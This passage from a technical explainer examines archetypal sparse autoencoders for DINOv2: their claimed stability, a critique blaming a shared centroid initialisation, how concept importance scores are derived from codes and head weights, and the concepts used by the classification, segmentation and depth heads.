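A holds the activations, and each row of W holds non-negative weights that add up to one, so each atom is a weighted average of activations. For example, weighting the activations (4, 0), (2, 4) and (0, 2) by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 gives the atom (2.5, 1.5). Other weights give other points in the triangle between the three activations, but no weights give (5, 5). The set of all points that such averages can reach is called the convex hull of the data. An ordinary SAE can also place atoms in directions where no activation lies.

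The formula is impractical as written because, for 32,000 atoms and the 365 million tokens in one pass through ImageNet, W would have nearly 12 trillion entries. Fel and colleagues therefore replace A with a much shorter list C of k-means centroids, which are averages of groups of tokens. They used 32,000 centroids in *Archetypal SAE* and 128,000 for the 32,000-concept dictionary, where W still has about 4 billion entries. The centroids stay fixed, and training adjusts only W. After every step, negative weights are set to zero and each row is rescaled to add up to one.

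Centroids have a drawback. Perfect reconstruction requires the extreme points of the data, the corners of the triangle in the example, and averaging pulls these inward. The relaxed archetypal SAE compensates with a small correction:

D = WC + Λ

Each row of Λ shifts one atom by at most δ. With this correction, the reconstruction error matched that of an ordinary TopK SAE, while stability remained high.

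The table gives results for DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts. The last column is one minus the average cosine similarity between an atom and the nearest real activation, so lower values mean the atoms are closer to the data.

| Method | Stability | Distance from data |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.710 | 0.451 |
| TopK | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU | 0.539 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 0.430 |
| Convex-NMF | 0.933 | 0.087 |
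| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 0.060 |

The relaxed version had an R² of 89.3%, nearly the same as TopK's 89.5%, and about 2% of its atoms were dead. On these figures, it combines the reconstruction accuracy of an SAE with the stability of the older methods. Its atoms are also close to the data, which is less surprising because the method builds them from data.

The constraint limits where atoms can lie, but the permitted region contains infinitely many dictionaries, so it is less obvious why two runs should agree. Fel and colleagues prove an upper bound on the distance between two archetypal dictionaries, which they describe as a loose form of stability. When both runs use identical data, the bound reduces to 2√c times the square root of the sum of the data matrix's squared entries. Any two dictionaries made of averages of that data satisfy the bound, however different they are, so it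 cannot explain a score of 0.927.

### A shared starting point

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, offer a simpler explanation. In the published implementation, W starts as the identity matrix, so each atom starts equal to the corresponding centroid. The centroids are the same in every run, so two archetypal SAEs begin with identical dictionaries and a stability of exactly 1. The encoder weights and batch order still differ, but the final stability will be high as long as the atoms stay near where they started. Ordinary SAEs in the same comparison start from different random atoms.

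Brzozowski and Chung separated the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point, using the example notebook for *Archetypal SAE*, which extracts concepts from DINOv2's patch tokens on photographs of rabbits. They repeated the test on the language model Pythia 160M. The table shows their distances as stability scores.

| Version | DINOv2 stability | DINOv2 R² | Pythia stability | Pythia R² |
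|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.567 | 0.573 | 0.800 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, centroid start | 0.757 | 0.542 | 0.830 | 0.758 |
| TopK, centroid start | 0.932 | 0.570 | 0.888 | 0.914 |

An ordinary TopK SAE that starts from the centroids is the most stable of the three on both models. Adding the constraint lowers stability and worsens reconstruction.

In another test, on Pythia alone, two archetypal SAEs were trained from different random starts. The distance between their dictionaries fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while two ordinary TopK SAEs reached 0.17 over the same training. Training on the data brought the archetypal dictionaries closer together, but more slowly than the unconstrained ones.

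Their other objection is that if all activations share a large average component, all atoms lean in the same direction, which raises the cosine between them. The average cosine between DINOv2's centroids was 0.298, and it fell to about zero once Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues state that they standardised the data, which would remove this offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library. An offset of this size could inflate a stability score, but it is too small to explain 0.927 by itself.

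Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that their experiments have limits. They used one class of images, one layer of one language model and one set of training choices. The DINOv2 dictionaries explained less than 60% of the variance, compared with almost 90% in the original study, so they may not behave like dictionaries trained on all of ImageNet. The random-start test did not include a vision model. The criticism of the original comparison still holds, because a high score between runs that began identically cannot show that independent runs converge.

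Fel and colleagues rely on the earlier stability results to justify the archetypal constraint for the 32,000-concept dictionary, which they describe as "initialized at random". If its atoms did start at random, the score of 0.927 does not apply to it, because that score came from a shared start. If they started from the centroids, another team with the same centroids could probably produce much the same dictionary. That would be useful for researchers who want a common list of concepts, but much of the agreement would come from the shared centroids, so it would be weak evidence that the concepts belong to DINOv2.

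### Whether the atoms are the right ones

A method that always returned the same 2,000 centroids would have a stability of 1 without having learned anything. Agreement between runs with different starts is better evidence. *Position* (2025), which argues that SAE research should prioritize consistent features, reports synthetic tests with known features. Agreement between runs correlated strongly with how well the SAEs recovered those features. Low agreement is therefore a warning sign, but the result does not show that high agreement is meaningful when it comes from a shared start.

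As well as measuring agreement, Fel and colleagues' *Archetypal SAE* includes two benchmarks for whether the atoms are correct, which partly answer the objection.

**Plausibility.** The first benchmark uses models that already have a classifier. For every class, it finds the atom with the highest cosine to the class's row of weights, a direction that the model demonstrably uses, and it averages these cosines over the classes. A score of 1 would mean that the dictionary contains every class direction. The results for 32,000 atoms are:

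| Model | TopK | Archetypal, δ = 0 | Relaxed, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.168 | 0.400 | 0.558 |
| ResNet | 0.313 | 0.613 | 0.621 |
| ViT | 0.294 | 0.372 | 0.501 |

The archetypal dictionaries are clearly closer to the class directions, although a cosine of 0.558 still means an angle of 56 degrees. The advantage of the relaxed version depends on the number of atoms. With 512 atoms for ConvNeXt, it scored 0.117 at δ = 1, below TopK's 0.168. TopK's score on ConvNeXt was the same with 32,000 atoms.

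The test may favour archetypal atoms for a reason unrelated to how the model works. The classifier's weights for a class tend to point towards typical activations of that class, because those activations have to score highly. A centroid is itself a typical activation, so an untrained list of centroids might score well too, but the benchmark compares only TopK and archetypal SAEs. It also leaves out DINOv2, whose training produces no classifier.

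The second benchmark, which tests identifiability, does include DINOv2. Fel and colleagues used an image generator to make twelve sets of objects, such as gems, flowers or playing cards, each containing 9 to 20 objects. They assembled collages of four different objects, 2,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. The SAE received one pooled activation per collage and had as many atoms as the set had objects. Ideally, each atom would represent one object.

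The benchmark scores each object using the concept and threshold that best predict its presence. The object is predicted to be present when the concept's code is above the threshold, and accuracy is the share of collages predicted correctly. On DINOv2, the strict archetypal SAE reached 94.8% and the relaxed one 94.5%, compared with 81.4% for TopK, 83.0% for Semi-NMF and 76.8% for k-means. The other three models gave similar results.

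These accuracies understate the difference between the methods because a rule that always answers "absent" would already score well. Each collage contains four objects, so that rule is right for 5 of 9 objects in the smallest set (56%) and 16 of 20 in the largest (80%). In a set of 16 objects, it would be right 75% of the time. Measured from that 75% baseline, TopK's 81.4% covers about a quarter of the distance to a perfect score, and the strict archetypal SAE's 94.8% covers about four fifths.

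The collage result is also the best evidence that the archetypal method does more than preserve its starting point, because k-means alone did poorly. However, k-means was at a disadvantage because it can assign only one atom to a collage that contains four objects. An ordinary SAE that started from the centroids would have been a fairer comparison, but Fel and colleagues did not test one. The task is also much easier than the real one, because the correct number of concepts is known in advance, the objects are separate, and each dictionary has at most 20 atoms.

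### Whether matched concepts do the same thing

Stability compares only the atoms. Atoms from two SAEs can point in the same direction and still fire on different patches, because each SAE has its own encoder. This can change a concept's rank, since its importance depends on its average code as well as its atom.

Li tested whether matched features have similar effects on the model's output. For each pair, Li subtracted one feature's contribution from every token at one layer, ran the remaining layers, and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the feature's partner from another run. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half as large as the first change. Each setting had five SAEs with different random initializations and 2,560 pairs.

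| Setting | Atoms | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

When Li shuffled the partners, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so chance does not explain the passes. Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but two fifths of the layer 6 pairs with high cosines failed.

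A formula shows how such a pair can fail. At the edited layer, the squared difference between the contributions of the two features, relative to the first contribution, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of the two atoms, ρ is the cosine of their codes across all tokens, and r is the ratio of the overall sizes of their codes. A pair needs a value of at most 0.25. With atoms at 0.95, codes at 0.9 and equal sizes, the result is 2 − 1.71 = 0.29, which is too high even though both cosines look excellent. Applied to the edited layer alone, this rule predicted the outcome at the output correctly for all but about 1% of the pairs.

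Fewer features passed with their partners in all four other runs. Of the 640 features tested in each setting, 50 did so at DINOv2's layer 6, 211 in SigLIP and 368 at DINOv2's layer 11. Li trained the SAEs on 4,000 images, and larger training sets might raise these numbers. The study did not include archetypal SAEs, so it is unknown how many of their matched concepts would pass.

### Other models and earlier stages of training

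If a concept reflects something in the images rather than a quirk of one network, other vision models might have it too. Researchers can test this by comparing codes to see whether two concepts fire on the same images. They cannot use cosines between atoms, because activations from different models can have different numbers of dimensions and their axes do not correspond.

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE jointly on several vision models, so the same code describes an image in all of them. As Li points out, this aligns the concepts by construction. The shared code gives a common vocabulary for comparing models, but the alignment is not evidence that each model would have produced the same concepts separately. There would be better evidence if SAEs trained on each model alone had concepts that fire on the same images.

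Codes can also be used to study how concepts change during training. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, saved vision transformers at many points in training and collected the cls token's activation at every layer. They trained a separate BatchTopK SAE for each layer at each training stage. To follow a feature, they ranked the images by how strongly they activated it and compared this ranking with rankings from other layers and stages.

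Järve and colleagues obtained the rankings in two ways and used whichever score was higher. The first method applies the original SAE to the new activations, which can miss a feature whose direction has rotated. The second finds the best-matching feature in the new SAE, which can fail if the new SAE did not learn that feature.

Here, a feature "migrates" when it becomes easiest to detect in a different layer. Most migration happened early in training, and features moved towards earlier layers more often than towards deeper ones. Features in deep layers settled sooner and more firmly than those in shallow layers. The size of the training set made little difference to most of the measures.

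These results concern only the cls token, so concepts for particular patches might develop differently. The method also tends to find continuity. It searches all the new SAE's features for the best match, and some will match fairly well by chance. It then counts a feature as present wherever its similarity exceeds half its highest score elsewhere. If that highest score is only 0.2, a similarity just above 0.1 is enough, so some apparent migrations may be weak resemblances between different features.

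## How a concept's importance to a task is calculated

A dictionary does not show which of its concepts a task head uses, even if every run produces the same dictionary. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a St Bernard. A concept for grass may help to reconstruct the photograph's activations, but the classifier may not need it to recognise the dog. Measuring importance is therefore a separate step that combines the dictionary with the head's weights.

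### Deriving the score

The dictionary gives A ≈ ZD, and a linear head computes Y = AWᵀ. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

Y ≈ ZDWᵀ = ZW′, where W′ = DWᵀ

W′ has one row per concept and one column per output. Its entry W′ᵢⱼ is the dot product Dᵢ · Wⱼ of concept i's atom and the head's weights for output j. In their study of DINOv2, Fel and colleagues call this the alignment between the concept and the output. When the code of concept i rises by one, the score of output j changes by W′ᵢⱼ.

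For a single token, the score of output j is the sum of all the codes, each multiplied by its alignment. The alignments are the same for every token, so averaging over many tokens only replaces each code with its mean. Concept i therefore contributes

φᵢⱼ = E(Zᵢ) W′ᵢⱼ

to the average score of output j. E(Zᵢ) is the mean of the concept's codes, including all the zeros.

In the DINOv2 paper, Fel and colleagues write the importance as φ = E(Z)W′, which sums over the concepts. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, this φ has one average score per class and no score for any single concept. They add that one can read the concepts' scores from E(Z) and the rows of W′. Ranking the concepts requires these separate terms φᵢⱼ, one for each pair of concept and class, which makes 32 million terms for 32,000 concepts and 1,000 classes.

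The product of code and alignment has an advantage over either factor alone because it does not depend on the atom's length. If an atom were twice as long, its codes would be half as large and its alignments twice as large, so its contributions would be the same. Contributions do depend on the scale of the head. Multiplying all of a classifier's weights by ten would multiply every contribution by ten without changing the predicted class. One can therefore compare contributions within a head, but comparing their raw sizes between a classification head and a depth head means little.

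The formula needs a small extension for DINOv2's classification head, because each class has 1,536 weights, half for the cls token and half for the averaged patches, while an atom has only 768 numbers. One solution is to treat the two halves separately, giving each concept two alignments with a class and two mean codes, one over cls tokens and one over patch tokens. If a concept has mean codes of 0.5 on cls tokens and 0.1 on patches, and alignments of 1 and 2, its contribution is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. A single average over all 261 tokens would make the first term almost zero, because only one of them is a cls token. Fel and colleagues describe the classifier as using both parts, but their formula has 768 weights per output and one average over tokens, so it is unclear how they treated the cls half.

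### Three concepts and one output

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The head has one output, with weights (2, −1). The third atom's alignment is then −0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = −2.

| Concept | Mean code | Alignment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −1 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.02 | −2 | −0.04 |

The contributions add up to −0.34, the average score of the output. The order of the concepts depends on which column one sorts by and on whether the sign counts:

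| Ranking by | Order |
|---|---|
| Mean code | 2, 1, 3 |
| Alignment | 1, 2, 3 |
| Contribution, with its sign | 1, 3, 2 |
| Size of contribution, ignoring the sign | 2, 1, 3 |

The rankings by mean code and by contribution agree here only by coincidence. If concept 1 had an alignment of 6, its contribution would be 0.60, the largest, although its mean code would still be second. Alignment alone is not enough either, because a given amount of concept 3 moves the score as much as the same amount of concept 1, but concept 3 occurs so rarely that it hardly affects the average.

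Ranking concepts by signed contribution puts the concept that raises the score most at the top. If the sign is ignored, the top concept is whichever changes the score most in either direction, and in this example it is evidence against the class.

Now suppose we average only over images of one class, where the mean codes are 0.80, 0.10 and 0. The contributions become 1.60, −0.10 and 0, and the average score is 1.50. Although the dictionary and the head are unchanged, concept 1's contribution is eight times what it was and is now the largest in both signed and absolute value.

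A mean also doesn't show how a concept's activity varies. A code of 0.5 on every token and a code of 10 on one token in twenty both have a mean of 0.5. The first concept adds the same amount to every image's score, so it cannot help distinguish images. The second makes a large difference to a few images. DINOv2's three position concepts fire across the whole dataset, and once the classification head has averaged the patches, "left" and "right" probably add much the same amount to every image's score. To find the concepts that separate images, one could rank them by how much their contribution varies from image to image.

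### Which scores are optimal, and by what standard

Fel and colleagues call their score "canonical" and justify it with a theorem from *A Holistic Approach*. The theorem concerns faithfulness, meaning how well importance scores predict what happens to the output when someone removes or adds concepts. It uses three criteria, which Fel and colleagues adapted from methods for testing the importance of pixels:

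- **C-Deletion** sets the codes to zero one after another, starting with the most important concept, and records the output after each step. A smaller area under the resulting curve is better, because it means that the score fell early.
- **C-Insertion** starts with all codes at zero and restores them, again starting with the most important concept. Here a larger area is better.
- **C-μFidelity** removes random sets of concepts, all of the same size. It is the correlation between the total importance of each set and the amount by which the output falls.

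The theorem makes several assumptions. The dictionary describes the last layer before the output, so the output is a linear function of the activations. The output is the score of one class, before conversion into a probability. The codes reconstruct the activation exactly. Removing a concept means setting its code to zero and leaving the other codes unchanged. The importance scores are calculated for a single image.

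Under these conditions, concept i contributes zᵢW′ᵢ to the score, where zᵢ is the concept's code in the image and W′ᵢ is its alignment with the class. Any importance measure that ranks the concepts by these contributions achieves the best possible C-Deletion and C-Insertion. Any measure of the form a × zᵢW′ᵢ + b, where a is positive, also achieves a C-μFidelity of 1.

Removing a set of concepts lowers the score by exactly the sum of their contributions, so removing the n concepts with the largest contributions gives the lowest score possible with n removals. Removing concepts in descending order of contribution therefore achieves the lowest score for every n. Fel and colleagues prove this formally by treating the problem as a weighted matroid, a mathematical structure in which always taking the best remaining item leads to the best overall result.

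The order in the theorem keeps the sign. Treating the mean codes of the worked example as the codes of one image, removal has these effects on the score:

| Order of removal | Start | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the sign (1, 3, 2) | −0.34 | −0.54 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Ignoring the sign (2, 1, 3) | −0.34 | 0.16 | −0.04 | 0 |

Removing concepts in signed order gives a lower score after both the first and the second removal. The difference is larger under C-μFidelity. For sets of two concepts, the signed contributions predict every change exactly, with a correlation of 1, while the unsigned contributions have a correlation of −0.77. The DINOv2 paper's map of concept importance shows the "relative magnitude" of each contribution. If that means the absolute value, the theorem does not apply to the map.

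The theorem applies to single images, whereas the DINOv2 score is an average over images. Because of linearity, if concepts must be removed in the same order from every image, removing them in order of average contribution gives the lowest average curve for those images. That order can still be poor for a particular image, which may not contain the top concept.

A more serious limit is that the theorem holds for any dictionary that reconstructs the activations, including the one formed by the 768 neurons themselves. A neuron's contribution is its value multiplied by the head's weight for it, and ranking neurons by this product is just as optimal by all three criteria. The theorem therefore supports the formula for a given dictionary, but it is not evidence that the dictionary has the right concepts. The criteria also measure importance by setting codes to zero, and for a linear head, a code's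 contribution is by definition the effect of doing so.

### Why several methods give the same answer

Attribution methods assign importance to a network's inputs. Fel and colleagues applied them to codes instead of pixels and showed that four of them are optimal in the theorem's sense. With a linear head, the score is the sum of all zᵢW′ᵢ plus a constant b, and each of the four methods reduces to the contribution zᵢW′ᵢ or a simple function of it.

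**Gradient × input** multiplies a concept's code zᵢ by the gradient of the output with respect to zᵢ. For a linear head, this gradient is W′ᵢ for every input, so the result is zᵢW′ᵢ.

**Integrated Gradients** averages the rate along a straight path from all codes at zero to their actual values, then multiplies by the code. The rate is constant along the path, so the result is again zᵢW′ᵢ. (The appendix of *A Holistic Approach* has an extra factor of one half here. It appears to be a slip, and it doesn't affect the ranking.)

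**Occlusion** subtracts the output without the concept from the output with it. All other terms cancel, leaving zᵢW′ᵢ.

**RISE** multiplies all codes by random numbers between 0 and 1 and averages the output over the cases in which concept i's code is unchanged. The other concepts' contributions are halved on average, so the result is b + ½(total + zᵢW′ᵢ), where the total is the sum of all contributions. Only zᵢW′ᵢ differs between concepts, so RISE ranks them by their contributions.

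Other methods leave the code out of the calculation. TCAV, an early method for measuring concept importance, uses only the gradient, which for a linear head equals the alignment. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the codes, which also gives the alignment. In the worked example, both methods would rate concept 3's effect the same as concept 1's. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies between such copies and gives zero for every concept, because a linear head's gradient is constant.

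The four optimal methods all do the same calculation on a linear head, so their agreement does not independently confirm a ranking.

### Heads that are not linear

The methods can give different results if the part of the network after the dictionary is nonlinear. For example, suppose two concepts each have a code of 1 and the output is their sum, capped at 1. Either concept alone is then enough to produce the full output.

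| Method | Concept 1 | Concept 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The gradient is zero because a small change in either code leaves the output at 1. Occlusion also gives zero because when one concept is removed, the other keeps the output at 1. Integrated Gradients starts from zero, where both concepts still affect the output, and divides the output equally between them.

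The total Sobol index comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertain inputs affect a model's output. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, introduced it for concepts. Their procedure multiplies each code by a random number between 0 and 1, reconstructs the activation, runs the rest of the network and repeats this many times. The index of concept i is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all random numbers except i's)] / Var(Y)

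The numerator is the average variance that remains when only concept i's random number can change. The index therefore includes the effects a concept has in combination with others. In the table, the two concepts' indices add up to 1.2 because both include the effect of their interaction.

Fel and colleagues used the Sobol index because neural network gradients are noisy, and more so the further a layer is from the output. They compared it with TCAV on more than 100,000 images by removing or adding concepts in each method's order of importance. The output changed more steeply with the Sobol order. They found the same with concepts from other extraction methods, including PCA. *FACE* (2025), a later concept extraction method, also uses Sobol indices instead of TCAV and cites this result.

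The comparison with TCAV does not make Sobol indices the better choice for a linear head. In that case the formula simplifies to

Sᵢ = (zᵢW′ᵢ)² / Σₖ (zₖW′ₖ)²

and squaring removes the sign. In the worked example the indices are 13.7%, 85.7% and 0.5%, so the top concept is the one that lowers the score most. If all contributions are positive, squaring does not change their order, and a Sobol ranking is then as good as the four optimal methods on C-Deletion and C-Insertion. It also costs far more. An image whose 261 tokens have eight codes each can contain about 2,000 different concepts. With the 32 random designs per concept used in *A Holistic Approach*, estimating their indices would take roughly 64,000 runs of the head, whereas the contributions need only one matrix multiplication.

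*A Holistic Approach* also compares eight importance methods at different depths of a ResNet50, a convolutional image classifier. The scores tended to be more faithful towards the end of the network on all three criteria. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend extracting concepts from the last layer before the output, where they used Integrated Gradients.

The theorem applies to the score of each interval but not to the distance that DINOv2's depth head reports, because the head's conversion of scores into a distance is not linear. The conference version of Fel and colleagues' paper specifies a linear normalisation, in which the head divides each score by the sum of all the scores and uses the results as weights to average the distances. With only two distances, 2 and 8 metres, and scores of 3 and 1, the estimate is (3 × 2 + 1 × 8) / 4 = 3.5 metres. Removing a concept that contributes half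 of each score leaves scores of 1.5 and 0.5, and the estimate is still 3.5 metres. Removing from the original scores a concept that contributes 1 to the second score and nothing to the first changes the estimate to 2 metres.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The derivation replaced A with ZD, but the two are only approximately equal. Writing R for the difference, the exact formula is

Y = ZW′ + RWᵀ

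No concept's importance includes the second term, which can be large even if R is small. In the earlier example, the token was (3, 1.6, 1.3), the reconstruction was (3, 1.2, 1.6), and the squared error was about 2% of the token's squared length. Suppose a head has the weights (0, 4, −3). The token's true score is 6.4 − 3.9 = 2.5, but the reconstruction's score is 4.8 − 4.8 = 0. Both active concepts are at right angles to the head's weights, so each contributes nothing, and the entire score comes from the reconstruction error.

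This example is extreme because the error lies exactly along the head's weights. Fel and colleagues report an R² of more than 88% for DINOv2, but that figure covers all tokens and directions together, so it does not limit the error for a particular head. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel when averaged over many tokens, so a dictionary may give the right average score but the wrong scores for individual images.

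A direct check is to give the head the reconstructed activations and measure how much its accuracy drops. If the drop is small, the concepts together contain most of what the head uses, although their individual importance scores may still be wrong. The cls token should also be checked separately, because an archetypal SAE for the same model had its largest errors there.

### Split and correlated concepts

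A ranking also depends on how finely the dictionary divides concepts. If a single fur atom has a mean code of 0.40 and an alignment of 1, it contributes 0.40 and ranks above a grass atom that contributes 0.30. A larger dictionary might instead have two almost identical fur atoms, one for light fur and one for dark. If each fires half as often as the single atom did, each contributes 0.20, and grass ranks first even though fur as a whole still contributes 0.40 and the head has not changed.

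Fel and colleagues found that a noticeable share of the atoms in DINOv2's dictionary form tight clusters of similar directions. The 100 most important concepts for each task are also more similar to one another than randomly chosen concepts are. A list of the top 100 may therefore contain several versions of one pattern and omit other patterns because the dictionary split them among too many atoms for any one to make the list. Summing the contributions of similar atoms before ranking them would reduce this problem, but would require choosing a similarity threshold.

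Splitting could also affect comparisons between kinds of concept. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) extracted 10,000 features from a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and measured each feature's complexity by how late in the network a linear model could recover it. Colours and simple lines had low complexity, while parts of objects, such as ears, had high complexity. Complex features tended to be less important. But if a dictionary uses more atoms for ears than for green, each ear atom will have a lower importance score for that reason alone. Comparing the summed importance of groups of related features could rule this out.

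Codes cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs two opposite atoms to describe a direction that the model uses both ways. Fel and colleagues found pairs of nearly opposite atoms, including one pair for white and black shirts. If the alignments of such a pair are 1 and −1 and the mean codes are 0.30 and 0.28, the contributions are 0.30 and −0.28. Both atoms look important when ranked by absolute value, although together they move the average score by only 0.02. They may still matter a lot for individual images, where usually only one of them is active.

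When there are more atoms than dimensions, the same activation can also have several correct decompositions. For example, with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), an activation of (1, 1) and head weights of (2, −1), the class score is 1. If the encoder uses the first two atoms, they contribute 2 and −1. If it uses only the third, with a code of 1.41, that atom contributes 1 and the others contribute 0. Both decompositions reconstruct the activation, but only the first includes an atom that lowers the class score. Sparsity favours the single atom, which makes the choice less arbitrary but does not show that the model works that way.

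Concepts that always occur together create a different ambiguity, in the head. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular atoms and always have equal codes. Heads with alignments of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) then give identical scores on all the data. Many training methods penalise large weights and would favour (1, 1), so each concept would get half the credit. A head trained differently could rely entirely on one concept and be just as accurate. The importance score correctly describes the head being analysed, but it doesn't show that the task requires a particular concept. For rabbits, the concept that fires everywhere except on the animal occurs in the same images as the concepts that fire on it, so a head that weighted these concepts differently may have been just as accurate.

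Finding concepts that share credit requires comparing their codes as well as their atoms, because the similarity of two atoms' directions only weakly predicts how often their concepts are active together. Fel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between the two measures.

### Which images to average over

The worked example gave different rankings for all images and for one class, and on ImageNet the difference can be much larger. Suppose a concept occurs only in pictures of rabbits, with a mean code of 0.80 there and an alignment of 2 with the class "rabbit". Rabbits are one class in a thousand, so the concept's mean code over the whole dataset is 0.0008 and its contribution is 0.0016. A general concept with a mean code of 0.01 in every class and an alignment of 0.5 contributes 0.005, about three times as much. Over rabbit pictures alone, the rabbit concept contributes 1.60 and the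 general concept still contributes 0.005.

Averaging a concept's code over all images gives the same mean for every class, so the rankings for "rabbit" and "fox" can differ only through the alignments. Averaging over each class's own images lets the mean codes differ too, which seems more suitable for explaining why the head predicts that class.

"The class's own images" can mean the images labelled with that class or the images the model assigns to it. In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues used the second group and warned that the choice matters. They argue that using only correctly classified images could hide biases and failures, because the aim is to understand the model rather than the people who labelled the images.

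Averages within a class can still combine several ways of recognising it, so *A Holistic Approach* describes importance in single images with two further measures. Prevalence is how often a concept is the most important one in an image, and reliability is the classifier's accuracy on those images. For lemons, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. A pile of round, yellow objects was less reliable, as the classifier was right on only 40% of the images where it was the top concept. A concept's average contribution would combine how often it occurs with how strongly it acts, and would not show whether the classification was correct.

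For DINOv2, the appendix that defines the score uses an average over tokens and images "in the evaluation set", without identifying the set. The datasets for the heads, listed in the conference version, are ImageNet for classification, ADE20K for segmentation and NYU Depth V2 for depth. The definition does not specify whether the average uses each head's own dataset, though that would be the natural choice.

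The choice of images affects comparisons between tasks. NYU Depth V2 shows indoor scenes, so concepts for furniture will have higher mean codes there than on ImageNet, and concepts for animals will have lower ones. If each task has its own images, a concept can rank higher for depth than for classification simply because it occurs more often in the depth images. Running all three heads on the same images would remove this effect, leaving only differences in the alignments and in which tokens the heads use.

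### From a thousand class scores to one

A concept contributes separately to each output. Measuring its importance to classification as a whole requires combining 1,000 contributions into one number, which can reasonably be done in several ways. The table shows three concepts and a classifier with only four classes.

| Concept | Contributions to the four classes | Sum | Average size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
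| A | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1.2, −1.2, 1.2, −1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The sum ranks B first, the average size ranks C first, and the largest contribution ranks A first. The sum is the hardest to defend, because B raises every class's score equally and so never changes which class scores highest. C separates two pairs of classes, but its contributions cancel in the sum.

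The problem B illustrates also affects single classes. A classifier's predictions depend only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same vector to every row of W changes the contributions without changing the predictions. Suppose the worked example has a second class, with weights (0, 1). Adding (−2, 2) to both rows turns (2, −1) and (0, 1) into (0, 1) and (−2, 3). Concept 1's contribution to the first class drops from 0.20 to 0, but the difference between the two class scores stays the same for any given image.

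Subtracting each concept's average contribution across the classes removes this arbitrary part. B's contributions all become 0, A's become 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and C's stay the same. The correction may be small in practice, because gradient descent with the standard classification loss does not shift all the class weights in the same direction. But it takes almost no computation and makes the scores depend only on things that can affect a prediction.

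The same question applies to segmentation categories. Depth outputs are also ordered. A concept that moves weight from 2 metres to 2.04 metres contributes to two intervals but barely changes the depth estimate, while one that moves the same weight from 2 to 8 metres changes it greatly. None of the three rules in the table distinguishes between these two concepts.

Fel and colleagues select the 100 most important concepts for each head, so they must have combined the outputs, but their definition of the score includes neither a rule for doing this nor a step that subtracts an average across classes. Another team with the same dictionary, heads and images could therefore follow the published formula and get a different top 100. The formula is less ambiguous for a single class because no outputs need to be combined, but the ranking still depends on which images are used to compute the mean codes.

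## Which concepts DINOv2's classification, segmentation and depth heads rely on

Fel and colleagues ranked the 32,000 concepts by their importance to each of the three heads. The top classification concepts include ones that fire on objects, on parts of objects, or everywhere except on the object. The top segmentation concepts follow the edges of objects, and the top depth concepts respond to perspective, shadows and changes in texture. The evidence ranges from counts over 1.4 million images to a few pictures that the researchers inspected. It all comes from the team that built the dictionary, and their conference paper, revised preprint and blog post sometimes describe the same result differently.

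### How much of the dictionary each head uses

Fel and colleagues plotted a histogram of importance scores for each head and found that the classification head used the largest part of the dictionary, followed by segmentation and then depth. They didn't report how many concepts each head used, or the cut-off above which a concept counts as used. The cut-off matters because almost every concept has some alignment with every head, and because scores from different heads are on different scales. One could instead count the fewest concepts that together make up 90% of a head's total importance, which would be three for contributions of 5, 3, 1 and 1.

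Their explanation is that the classification head probably has a higher rank. The rank of a head is the number of linearly independent rows in its weight matrix W, and a head with a lower rank ignores more directions. If activations had three numbers, a head with the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) would have rank 2, because the third row is the sum of the other two. This head could not use the atom (0, 0, 1), which is orthogonal to all three rows.

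Patch tokens have 768 dimensions, so a classifier with 1,000 classes can have a rank of up to 768. ADE20K's 150 categories limit the segmentation head to rank 150, and the depth head's 256 distance intervals limit it to rank 256. Fel and colleagues found that segmentation uses more concepts than depth, the opposite of what these limits alone would suggest. Their explanation could still be right, because the depth head's rows for 2 metres and 2.04 metres are probably almost the same, so its effective rank may be far below 256. The singular values of each head's weight matrix W, which measure how strongly the head uses each independent direction, would settle this, but the paper doesn't report them.

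The order could also arise because a classifier has more outputs, which gives each concept more chances to contribute strongly to at least one of them. If Fel and colleagues scored each head on its own dataset, ImageNet's wider range of subjects would also have activated more concepts. Training a classifier on 150 of the 1,000 classes and scoring all the heads on the same images would separate these effects from those of the tasks themselves.

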